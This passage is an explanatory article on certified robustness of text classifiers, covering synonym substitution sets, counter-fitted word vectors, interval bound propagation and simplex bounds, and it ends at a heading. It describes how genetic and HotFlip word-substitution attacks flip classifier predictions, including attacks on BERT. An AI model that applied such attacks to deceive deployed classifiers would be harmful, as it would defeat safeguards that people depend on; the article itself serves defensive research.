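# Word-substitution sets in certified text robustness: products of synonyms, anchoring and meaning drift

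## Text classifiers, synonym swaps and what a certificate proves

Certified text robustness is a branch of machine learning that aims to prove that a program for sorting texts into categories will give the same answer after someone rewords the text. Rewording usually means replacing words with near-synonyms, chosen from a short list for each word, and the proof must hold for every sentence these swaps can produce. Researchers produced the first such proofs for neural networks in 2019, and by the end of 2025 they were producing them for large language models too, as in *CluCERT* (2025).

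Text classifiers are programs that "assign predefined categories to free-text documents" (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015, *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*). The standard example is sentiment analysis, in which the classifier labels a film review positive or negative. Engineers train the classifier on labelled reviews, adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. Given a new review, the network computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score.

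A cruder method would add a point for each positive word and subtract one for each negative word. Stanford's *Deeply Moving*, the web page of a 2013 sentiment project, includes a sentence that this method gets wrong: "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on the others, which helps with sentences like that. It also means nobody can tell by inspection how changing one word will affect the score.

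Most experiments in the field use the same few public datasets:

- IMDB, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. Many run to hundreds of words.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 11,855 single sentences from film reviews, with sentiment labels on 215,154 phrases inside them. SST-2 is the version with only two labels.
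- SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, has 570,152 pairs of sentences. The classifier must say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".
- AG News, which Zhang and colleagues assembled along with the next two, has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items (headline plus short description) in four topics.
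- Yelp has customers' reviews, labelled either by number of stars or simply as positive or negative. The two-label version has 560,000 training texts.
- Amazon has product reviews in the same two formats, with 3.6 million training texts in the two-label one.

### Word vectors and the trouble with opposites

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (often 300 of them) that places the word as a point in space. The vectors come from counting or predicting which words occur near each other. This approach relies on the distributional hypothesis that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English readers do not know. Readers who learn that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb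 over rice, and who have read the same about spinach and chard, will guess that it is a leafy green. Similarly, a sentiment classifier can deal with a word that never appeared in training if words with nearby vectors did.

Words that appear in similar contexts can still differ in meaning, and opposites are the worst case. A sentence calling a hotel "expensive" may be otherwise identical to one calling it "inexpensive". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Because "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are opposites of "expensive", a synonym list built from these neighbours would allow substitutions that reverse the meaning.

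Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and moves them. It needs a list of synonym pairs and a list of antonym pairs. Theirs held 31,828 and 12,802 pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, drawn from a paraphrase database called PPDB and, for antonyms, also from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word senses. Distance between two vectors is d = 1 − cos(angle between them), so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The procedure then minimises the sum of three costs:

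- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two words are at right angles or further apart;
- for each synonym pair, d itself, which disappears only when they point the same way;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, max(0, new d − old d), which penalises pulling them apart and so preserves what the original vectors had captured.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites were gone, but "afford" is not a synonym of "expensive" or even the same part of speech. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". On SimLex-999, which tests how well a similarity ranking of word pairs matches human judgements, counter-fitting raised the correlation for GloVe from 0.41 to 0.58. That is a large gain, but it still leaves plenty of disagreement. Mrkšić and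 colleagues also listed 17 pairs that a different set of vectors had got badly wrong, and counter-fitting repaired eight of them. "Bride" and "groom" stayed too close together, as did "breakfast" and "dinner".

These leftovers matter because much of the work on word substitution uses counter-fitted neighbours as its synonym lists. Even the best list would be approximate. Synonymy holds between senses of words (a "mouse" may be a rodent or a computer device), but vectors of this type give each word one point for all its senses. Jurafsky and Martin also note that probably no two words have exactly the same meaning.

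### How a swap changes a prediction

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used such lists to attack classifiers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their program picks a word in the review and looks up its eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours, discarding any beyond a set distance. A language model then removes candidates that fit the context badly, and the program chooses the remaining word that most raises the score of the wrong label. It does this to a population of altered reviews, recombines the most successful ones and repeats, which is why later papers call it the genetic attack. The attack needs access only to the classifier's outputs.

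One negative IMDB review contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters" changed the classifier's prediction from negative, at 78.0% confidence, to positive, at 59.8%. This kind of word-substitution attack changed the prediction for 97% of the reviews tried, replacing 14.7% of the words on average.

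Sometimes changing one word is enough to flip the label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran a version of the same attack on an ordinarily trained network. The network labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". Neither verb evaluates the film, and "worse than" appeared in both versions.

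Ordinary training has not fixed this problem. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) trained two standard types of network on IMDB and got about 89% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Under three different attacks, accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 2.6% on reviews the networks had originally classified correctly. These networks are small by 2026 standards, but most certification papers study networks of this kind.

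### Searching for a bad swap and proving there is none

An attack that finds a permitted variant of a review that flips the prediction proves that the classifier is not robust on that review, but a failed attack proves very little. Jia and colleagues calculated that under their synonym lists the median IMDB review has 10^31 permitted variants, and the largest number for any review was 10^271, so a search can check only a tiny fraction of them.

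On short texts, trying every variant shows how much a search misses. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using SST sentences with up to three changes. A classifier trained to resist keyboard typos chosen by an attack called HotFlip had 74.9% accuracy under that attack but 25.8% under exhaustive checking. With synonyms the gap was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, but a sentence had at most 5,136 variants, compared with a maximum of more than 1.4 million with typos. HotFlip still missed some simple synonym swaps, such as changing "hollywood too rarely provides" to "hollywood too rarely gives", which turned a positive prediction negative. The small gap for synonyms gives little reassurance about IMDB, where the number of variants is astronomically larger.

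A certificate is a proof that a classifier predicts the same label for every sentence in a given set. One family of methods instead gives a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence. Trying every sentence would prove that the label stays the same, but it is more practical to calculate a limit that the network's output cannot cross for any sentence in the set.

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive when its score is above zero, and it gives one review a score of −2. If a calculation shows that no permitted variant of that review can score above −0.3, the classifier labels every variant negative and the review is certified. The calculation is sound if its limit is never below the true maximum score, and loose to the extent that the limit exceeds that maximum. A limit of +0.2 gives no certificate, because the true maximum might be +0.2, which would flip the label, or −0.1, which would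 not. A sound method can therefore fail to certify a review on which the classifier is robust, but it never certifies one that has a label-flipping variant.

Fast certification methods give looser limits than exact methods, which Huang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale. The fast methods replace the set of variants with a larger, simpler region that contains it, so whatever they prove about the whole region also holds for every variant. But the region also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and the worst of these may be what makes the limit so loose. When Huang and colleagues gave the classifier itself counter-fitted vectors, which put synonyms closer together, the region shrank and the number of examples they could certify increased by up to 33.2%.

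All this gives two measurable numbers on either side of one that is usually out of reach. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and for which there is a certificate. True robust accuracy is the share that it gets right on every variant. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still gets right after a search has done its worst. For the same texts and the same set of variants,

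certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left-hand inequality is soundness. The right-hand one holds because a search can miss bad variants but cannot invent them, provided it stays inside the set. Jia and colleagues measured both ends for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB test reviews:

| How they trained the network | Accuracy under genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
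|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Extra training on randomly reworded reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training to make the certificate succeed | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the second network, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. For the third, it lies within a range of 0.8 points, even for sets of 10^31 sentences. But the third network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% with ordinary training. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack ran for over three hours.

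Many papers also set a count budget, R, which is the largest number of positions at which a variant may differ from the original sentence. Certified accuracy then becomes a curve that falls as R grows. On SST-2, AG News and other datasets, *CluCERT* computes certified accuracy at R as the share of test inputs whose certificate covers at least R changed words.

Not every paper separates the upper and lower bounds. Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, but in their results this figure is accuracy under a search attack, measured only on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. Since the network's ordinary accuracy on that dataset was 63.3%, the figure over all test texts would be nearer 57%. The paper also derives a limit on how far the output can move, which could support certificates,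 but the 90.7% was not calculated from that limit. It is a good result against one attack, but it proves nothing about the variants that the attack did not try.

### What the proof leaves to the choice of set

A certificate is a theorem about a set of sentences that someone has chosen. Jia and colleagues say they choose substitutes so that the new sentence is "likely to be grammatical and have the same label". That is a judgement about English, and the proof doesn't check it. If the set for a negative review contains a sentence that any reader would call positive, the proof still holds, and it guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label that sentence negative.

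How strict the set has to be depends on the task. A sentiment label can stay the same even when substitutions change the meaning considerably: a film with a "horrific" plot is as bad as one with a "terrible" plot, and changing "kids" to "youngsters" in a description of the audience doesn't affect the label. SNLI labels are more sensitive to changes in meaning. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the attack replaces "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence of a pair, and the prediction goes from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction is plainly wrong. A sentence about a runner striving for the finish line probably still entails one about a racer, if the finish line implies a race, but a slightly worse synonym could have changed the right answer along with the predicted one.

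The certified sets allow more than that single swap. They allow one at every position, or at up to R positions, with each word chosen separately, so differences too small to notice individually may together change the sentence's meaning. Jia and colleagues tried to limit this meaning drift by fixing every word's substitutes according to the original sentence, so that substitutes could not be replaced in turn. The value of the resulting certificates depends on whether every sentence in such a set means what the original meant, or at least deserves the same label.

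## How separate word choices are combined into one set of sentences

Building the set starts with one list per word. For position i of a sentence x, the substitution set S(x,i) holds the words that may stand there, including the original word. The product set then contains every sentence that someone could make by picking one word from each list, with no pick affecting any other. For a sentence of L words,

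B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i from 1 to L }.

Jia and colleagues use three swaps as an illustration that can be applied to the phrase "the best films ever made": "better" for "best", "movies" for "films" and "delivered" for "made". Three positions have two options each and the others have one, so the product set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. These include "the best movies ever made" and also "the better movies ever delivered", which is not natural English but is in the set because each word is chosen independently.

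A count budget R removes the sentences with too many changes:

B_R(x) = { x′ ∈ B(x) : x′ differs from x at no more than R positions }.

In the example, R = 1 leaves four phrases and R = 2 leaves seven. Setting R = L removes nothing. Every member of either set has the same length and word order as the original, so neither set covers inserted, deleted or reordered words.

### Where the lists come from

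Jia and colleagues start from the rule in the genetic attack, which takes a word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a distance limit as its substitutes. The vector space covers 50,000 words, and a word outside it has no substitutes. Training for certificates rewards a network for relying on words that cannot be changed, so they deleted all words outside the space from the IMDB reviews before classifying them. But 24,389 of the words inside the space, almost half, also have no neighbour within the limit. Those words stayed in the reviews, so some of the incentive presumably remains.

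Huang and colleagues take synonym pairs from the PPDB paraphrase database and filter them by part of speech. This filter would stop "afford" from replacing "expensive", but it can let one adverb replace another even when the two aren't interchangeable. In one of their SST sentences, a film "fails loudly in execution". Replacing "loudly" with "aloud" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

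*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a similarity threshold with no cap on the number of substitutes. It processes GloVe vectors with counter-fitting and a second clean-up method, then accepts every word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8. A threshold makes synonymy symmetric, so if "movie" is on the list for "film", then "film" is on the list for "movie". A rule that takes the eight nearest words doesn't guarantee this, because "movie" may be one of the eight words nearest to "film" while eight other words are nearer to "movie" than "film" is.

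Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, also take the nearest neighbours within a distance limit. Bouri and colleagues do the same a year later, with eight neighbours and a limit of 0.5. The later paper describes the vector space only as GloVe. If that means the unprocessed vectors, the neighbours could include opposites, such as "cheaper" for "expensive". The attacks in the paper's experiments also take substitutes from other sources, including WordNet and HowNet (a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units), so they may try sentences outside the set it defines.

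Both papers call it unrealistic to assume, as most certified defences do, that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own product sets, because a proof about S(x,i) doesn't cover a word missing from S(x,i). Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" symbol to every list as a crude way to cover attacks that use words outside it.

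*CluCERT* has the most elaborate word lists, but they form a noise set, from which the smoothed classifier draws its random alterations. The method combines WordNet synonyms with embedding neighbours and specialist vocabularies, fills randomly masked positions from this pool, and discards altered sentences whose overall similarity to the original is too low. The paper states its certificate for any sentence that differs from the input in at most a given number of words, whatever the new words are. In the notation above, S(x,i) is the whole vocabulary, and only R limits the set.

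### A filter that tests one substitute at a time

A list of neighbours takes no account of context. Jia and colleagues therefore add a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is. They keep a neighbour w at position i only if

log P(window with w at position i) ≥ log P(original window) − 5,

where the window runs from six words before position i to six words after it. With natural logarithms, a drop of 5 means that a substitute may make the 13-word passage up to about 148 times less probable. That is a loose requirement, meant to remove nonsense rather than to find the best synonym. The original genetic attack looked only one word to each side, because its language model was slower.

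The language model scores each substitute with the other twelve words in the window unchanged. If substitutes for two adjacent words both pass, the product set includes the sentence with both changes, even though the model never scored them together. A 200-word review needs at most 1,600 of these tests, eight per word, whereas testing the combinations would require going through the whole product set.

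In one negative review that Jia and colleagues print, the attack changed "creepy guy that you just ca n't get past" to "terrifying buddy that you only ca n't get last". "Terrifying" is a reasonable substitute for "creepy", and "buddy" can sometimes replace "guy", but a "terrifying buddy" is a different sort of character from a "creepy guy". "Last" makes little sense as a substitute for "past" even by itself, which shows that the threshold also admits poor substitutes.

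The filter applies only at test time. Jia and colleagues trained the network to be robust to all the neighbours, including those the filter would remove, because they did not want it to specialise to one language model. Their certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB therefore applies to the filtered sets. On the larger, unfiltered sets it would be the same or lower.

### Counting the sentences

The size of the product set is the product of the list sizes, |S(x,1)| × |S(x,2)| × … × |S(x,L)|. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give this formula and a bound for the budgeted set. An exact count is easy when every position has the same number of substitutes, v, not counting the original word. There are C(L,k) ways to choose which k positions change, and v^k ways to fill them, so

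|B_R(x)| = C(L,0) + C(L,1)·v + C(L,2)·v² + … + C(L,R)·v^R.

For 20 words with four substitutes each and R = 3:

| Words changed | Ways to choose the positions | Ways to fill them | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 190 | 16 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 64 | 72,960 |
| Total | | | 76,081 |

A computer can classify 76,081 sentences one by one. Without a budget, each of the 20 positions has five options, so the set contains 5^20 sentences, or about 9.5 × 10^13, which is more than a billion times as many. Almost all of them are heavily rewritten. In a sentence drawn at random from the set, each word has a four in five chance of being a substitute, so on average 16 of the 20 words are new.

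If at most R words can be replaced and R is fixed, the number of possible sentences grows polynomially with the text's length L. Yang and colleagues bound this number by C(L,R)·m^R, where m is the size of the largest substitution list including the original word, and conclude that checking every sentence takes polynomial time. That can still be impractical, since a 200-word text with four substitutes per word has about 84 million variants at R = 3 and more than 3 × 10^14 at R = 6.

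Real synonym lists vary in length. The largest sets that Huang and colleagues found for synonym swaps in SST had 49 sentences at R = 1, 674 at R = 2 and 5,136 at R = 3. These sets are small, since six words with full lists under the eight-neighbour rule would already give 48 single swaps. Checking every sentence became impractical at R = 6.

At the other extreme, Jia and colleagues set no budget for IMDB. A word with a full list has nine options, so about 33 such words would be enough to produce the median of 10^31 variants per review, and about 284 would produce the maximum of 10^271. Many words in a typical review must therefore have few substitutes or none.

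In sets this large, sentences that flip the label can be very rare and still numerous. If one variant in a million flips the label, a set of 10^31 contains 10^25 that do, and one is enough to rule out a certificate. Yang and colleagues estimated the share of such sentences by random sampling, which takes the same number of samples however large the set is. About 26,500 samples give an estimate within one percentage point at 99% confidence. They tested BERT, a widely used pretrained language network, and found that in more than 90% of cases it had a better than 0.9 chance of withstanding random substitutions. Yet deliberate attacks on BERT succeeded on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews.

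### What the count budget limits

R limits only the number of positions that change. In "a dull film with a lovely score", replacing "film" with "movie" counts as one change, and so does replacing "dull", the word the verdict depends on. A doubtful synonym also counts the same as a perfect one. Even with R = 1, an attacker can choose the most important word in the text and replace it with the worst substitute on its list.

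The same R also allows a different share of the words to change depending on the length of the text. Three changes affect 30% of a 10-word sentence but 1.5% of a 200-word review. Over a test set of mixed lengths, "at most three words" and "at most 10% of the words" therefore describe different sets, and certified accuracies for the two aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues point out that a count and a percentage are easy to convert into each other, but each text length needs its own conversion. Changing a small percentage of the words can still change a model's prediction. The successful attacks on BERT changed 4.5 words on average, in reviews that often run to hundreds of words.

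Papers differ widely in the budgets they use:

| Work | Words that may replace the original | Number of words that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours, filtered by a language model at test time | All |
| Huang and colleagues | PPDB synonyms, filtered by part of speech | 3 in training, 1 to 6 in testing |
| Ye and colleagues | Every word with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | R in the theory, all in the experiments |
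| Bouri and colleagues | Up to 8 neighbours within distance 0.5 | All |
| *CluCERT* | Any word | Calculated for each text; average 1.58 on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News |

Small budgets are common where the method, or the check on it, requires a lot of computation or becomes weak as the budget R grows. Bouri and Saoud write that ARC, an earlier method for sets defined by string transformations, is effective only up to two substitutions.

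The table doesn't rank the methods. A certificate for all positions may cover only eight hand-picked neighbours per word, while *CluCERT*'s covers any replacement at one or two positions. Neither set contains the other. *CluCERT* also first has a language model remove the less informative words, so its radius counts changes only among the words that remain.

### Why the choices are independent

Because each word is chosen independently, a very large set of sentences can be described by short lists of words. In the earlier example, twenty lists of five words, with 100 entries in total, define all 9.5 × 10^13 sentences. A proof method can work with the lists without writing out the sentences.

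The advantage is easiest to see for a score that is a sum with one term per word. Let cᵢ(w) be what word w contributes at position i. The highest score in the product set is then

max over B(x) of Σ cᵢ(x′ᵢ) = Σ max over S(x,i) of cᵢ(w).

The best word at each position is the best whatever happens elsewhere, so 100 lookups find the exact maximum over all the sentences.

A budget of R substitutions complicates this only slightly, because only the R largest score increases count. The negative review from the earlier example scores −2, and its label flips if the score rises above zero. Five of its words have substitutes, and the best swap for each would raise the score by 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With no budget, the maximum score is −2 + 2.3 = +0.3, so the review is not certified. With R = 2, the maximum is −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so it is certified.

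Neural networks don't simply add up word scores, but some certification methods enclose the output between two functions that do. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) handles the budget in this setting by going through the sentence one word at a time. Let g(i,j) be the highest total for the first i words with exactly j of them replaced. The last of these words is either the original or a substitute, so

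g(i,j) = max{ g(i−1,j) + cᵢ(xᵢ), g(i−1,j−1) + max cᵢ(w) },

where w ranges over the substitutes for word i. When j = 0, only the first option exists. The largest g(L,j) with j ≤ R is the upper limit. It is exact for the sum, though the sum itself may be a loose limit on the network's output. The recursion works because replacing one word never alters another word's list.

Other proof methods use independence differently. Interval bound propagation starts with a separate range for each position, although Huang and colleagues need a simplex instead to account for R. The smoothing bound of Ye and colleagues multiplies together one factor for each changed position.

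A rule that linked the word choices would make these shortcuts invalid. Grammatical agreement is one such rule, since "was" may replace "were" only if the subject also changes. One of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print contains "The three leads was all good actors", because the product set could not make the verb depend on the noun. A researcher could ignore the rule and still soundly certify the product set, but a single ungrammatical sentence that changed the predicted label would prevent certification, even if every grammatical sentence kept the label.

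Huang and colleagues compare their sets to word lattices, a more flexible description that speech recognition and translation programs use to store huge numbers of candidate sentences as paths through a graph. A lattice can have one path through a singular noun and verb and another through the plural pair, without allowing a singular noun with a plural verb or the reverse. The product set is the simplest kind of lattice, in which any word at one position can follow any word at the position before it.

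## How interval bound propagation certifies the set

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside a network with two numbers, a lower limit and an upper limit. It starts from limits on the word vectors and works forward one layer at a time to limits on the final score. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, where an attacker may change each pixel slightly. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both adapted it to text in 2019. IBP needs two passes through the network for each text, one for the lower limits and one for the upper, whether the text's set holds eight sentences or 10^31.

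### From word lists to boxes

For each position i, Jia and colleagues look up the vector φ(w) of every word in the substitution set and keep the smallest and largest value in each coordinate j:

lower(i,j) = min φ(w)ⱼ and upper(i,j) = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x,i).

For each position, these limits describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the listed words. Since the product set lets each word vary independently, the boxes together contain every sentence in the set.

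In a simple example, the review is "good film" and each word vector is a single number. "Good" is 1.0 and may become "great" (1.3) or "fine" (0.6). "Film" is 0.1 and may become "movie" (0.0). The classifier adds the two numbers, subtracts 0.5 and predicts positive if the result is above zero, so the original scores 0.6. The boxes are the intervals from 0.6 to 1.3 and from 0.0 to 0.1. The lowest possible score is 0.6 + 0.0 − 0.5 = 0.1 ("fine movie") and the highest is 1.3 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.9 ("great film"). Every score is above zero, which certifies all six phrases as positive. A count budget of R = 1 excludes "fine movie" and raises the lowest score to 0.2 ("fine film"), while the highest stays at 0.9, so the smaller set is certified too.

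Both ranges are exact because, with one number per word, each end of an interval is the value of a real word. This no longer holds with more coordinates. Suppose a position allows two words with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron adds the coordinates. Either word gives 1, but the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed bounds are 0 and 2. A box in 300 dimensions has 2^300 corners, and at most nine of the points inside it are words on the list.

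Jia and colleagues reduce this waste by passing each word's pretrained vector through a small trainable layer before they take the smallest and largest values to form the box. This is valid as long as the layer handles each word separately, and it lets training arrange the synonyms so that a box fits them closely. With this layer, their convolutional network (one that looks at short runs of neighbouring words) reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews, compared with at most 52.2% when they left the layer out or formed the box before it.

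### Through the layers to the score

Each kind of layer needs its own rule for turning limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. If the inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. In the "good film" example, the input midpoints are 0.95 and 0.05 and the half-widths are 0.35 and 0.05. The score therefore has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.4, which again gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

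An activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two limits of the input gives the limits of the output. For example, an input between −0.2 and 0.5 gives an output between 0 and 0.5.

Multiplying two uncertain numbers takes slightly more work because either may be negative. The smallest and largest products always occur when both numbers are at one of their limits, so the computer calculates all four combinations. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 0.5 and 3, the four products are −0.5, −3, 1 and 6, and the result lies between −3 and 6. LSTMs need this rule because they process a text word by word and multiply their running memory by "gates" that control how much of it to keep.

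Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention layers use it to decide how much each word should count. A word's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper weight of word c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(l_j) over the other words),

where u and l are the upper and lower limits on the scores. The lower weight swaps the two. If two words both have scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The limits are correct for each weight alone, but the next layer treats the weights as unrelated and must allow for both being 0.73, although real weights cannot add up to 1.46.

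After the last layer, a two-label classifier has a lower and an upper limit on one score, and the text gets a certificate if both are on the correct side of zero. With more labels, the lower limit on the correct label's score has to exceed the upper limit on every other label's score.

### Training the network to be easy to certify

Applied to an ordinary network, all this proves almost nothing, as the 0.1% certified accuracy in the earlier table showed. Jia and colleagues therefore made the limits part of the training objective. For each training text they minimise

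(1 − κ) × normal loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where the loss measures how badly the network does on the correct label, and the worst-case loss is the upper limit that IBP gives for it over the whole product set. On IMDB they set κ to 0.8. Every step of the bound calculation is differentiable, so the usual training algorithm can adjust the weights to lower it.

Training works badly when the boxes start at full size, so each box starts out shrunk towards the original word and grows to full size over many passes through the data. Without this gradual start, certified accuracy on the development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM.

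The convolutional network did best on IMDB, with the 74.2% certified accuracy given earlier, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by eight points. A simpler network that averages the word vectors had 68.9% certified accuracy and 70.5% accuracy under attack, and the LSTM had 63.0% and 64.7%. On SNLI, where only the second sentence of each pair could change, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 83% to 79%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual.

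The robust convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network managed on reviews it wasn't trained on, so the lost accuracy does not look like ordinary overfitting. Making the robust network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter limits might help.

Training also changed the kind of mistake that remained. The genetic attack rarely succeeded against the robust network by making many small changes. When it did succeed, it usually changed only a couple of words. Most remaining errors were on reviews where the network had been unsure before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. This improvement suits a set that allows every word to change at once, where the danger is that many small effects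 add up.

### Stretching single swaps to cover a budget

A box cannot express a limit on how many words change, because it lets every position vary at once. A certificate for "at most three changes" would therefore have to cover sentences with every word changed. For sets with such a limit, Huang and colleagues replace the box with a simplex.

They start with R = 1. Write x for the original sentence, as one long list of all its word vectors, and p₁, p₂, …, p_M for the M sentences that differ from it by a single listed swap. The region is the convex hull of these points and x, meaning every weighted average of them. For a larger budget they keep the same M directions and stretch each one to R times its length:

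z_m = x + R(p_m − x).

The new region is the convex hull of x and the stretched points. It contains every sentence with R swaps, which takes two lines to prove. Write d_m = p_m − x for the change that swap m makes. Swaps at different positions alter different parts of the list, so a sentence with swaps 1 to R is x + d₁ + … + d_R. The average of the matching stretched points is

(z₁ + … + z_R)/R = x + (R·d₁ + … + R·d_R)/R = x + d₁ + … + d_R,

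which is the same sentence. If there are only k swaps, the average uses k stretched points and R − k copies of x.

Using the simplex saves a great deal of computation. In the earlier example of 20 words with four substitutes each, it has 81 corners, while there are 76,081 sentences at R = 3. If the first layer is affine with an ordinary activation function, each of its outputs reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. Huang and colleagues so pass only the corners through that layer, record the smallest and largest value of each output, and use plain intervals for the later layers.

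The drawback is that the region contains points where one word has moved R times as far as a substitute on its list would move it. For "good film", the corners at R = 1 score 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, so the range is exact. At R = 2, doubling the move from "good" to "fine" puts the first word at 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, far below any word on its list, and the score at −0.2. The simplex therefore fails to certify the phrase, even though R = 2 only allows both words to be substituted, which gives the full product set that the box certified with a lowest score of 0.1.

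In a long text with a small budget, the simplex usually gives a tighter bound than the box. Suppose one word in a 20-word text could lower the score by 0.4 and each of the others by 0.1. The true worst case for three swaps is a drop of 0.6. The simplex allows 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the box allows 0.4 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.3. Since both regions contain the whole budgeted set, calculating both bounds and keeping the tighter one would also be sound.

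Huang and colleagues trained a shallow convolutional network on SST this way, with R = 3 and a final weight of 0.75 on the worst-case loss. The sets were small enough to check every sentence, so their figures are true robust accuracy rather than a bound on it:

| Training method (SST, synonyms, R = 3) | Accuracy on unaltered sentences | Accuracy on every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 69.8% |
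| Random rewording | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Against HotFlip attacks | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| IBP with the simplex | 81.7% | 76.5% |

Training with interval bound propagation gained 1.9 points over attack-based training but lost 3.3 points on unaltered sentences, which is a poor trade-off for sets this small. With keyboard typos, which produce many more variants, it scored 73.1%, against 25.8% for attack-based training.

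### Why the limits loosen with depth

IBP tracks the range of each number but not where the number came from. Suppose two neurons both pass on the value for "good", which lies between 0.6 and 1.3, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but IBP computes it from the two ranges alone and returns the range −0.7 to 0.7. This happens throughout the network because every layer after the first combines numbers that depend on the same words.

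The error can grow quickly because the affine rule multiplies interval widths by |W|. Positive and negative weights both add to the width, even when their effects would cancel in the network itself. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 2, the intervals double in width at every affine layer, and ten layers can make them 1,024 times as wide. ReLU may narrow the intervals but never widens them. Huang and colleagues studied only shallow networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

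In a network that reads word by word, each word adds a step, which in the simplest case is h_t = a·h_{t−1} + v_t, where h_t is the running state and v_t is the number for the current word. If each word's interval has width w and |a| is below 1, the state's width approaches w/(1 − |a|), which is 10w for a = 0.9. If |a| is 1 or more, the width grows without limit as the text gets longer. These intervals are still exact, because each word enters the sum only once. In an LSTM, the factor a is a gate that depends on the words, so the product rule adds slack at every step.

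Jia and colleagues attribute their LSTM's weaker results to these long chains of calculation, but they also found that training can overcome this problem on a toy task. The network had to predict whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace each word in between with any word. They certified all 1,000 test cases on sequences of 3 to 10 words.

The ranking of network types on IMDB has since become less clear. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares seven types under synonym substitution, including a convolutional network, an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design that, like the LSTM, carries a running state from word to word. The experiment was pre-registered to test whether certified training of Mamba carries over to contexts of unlimited length. At least one of the networks with a running state certified more than the convolutional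 network did, reversing the 2019 order. The paper presents its figures as measurements of what the certificates cover and does not claim that the training method is an improvement.

### Linear limits and transformers

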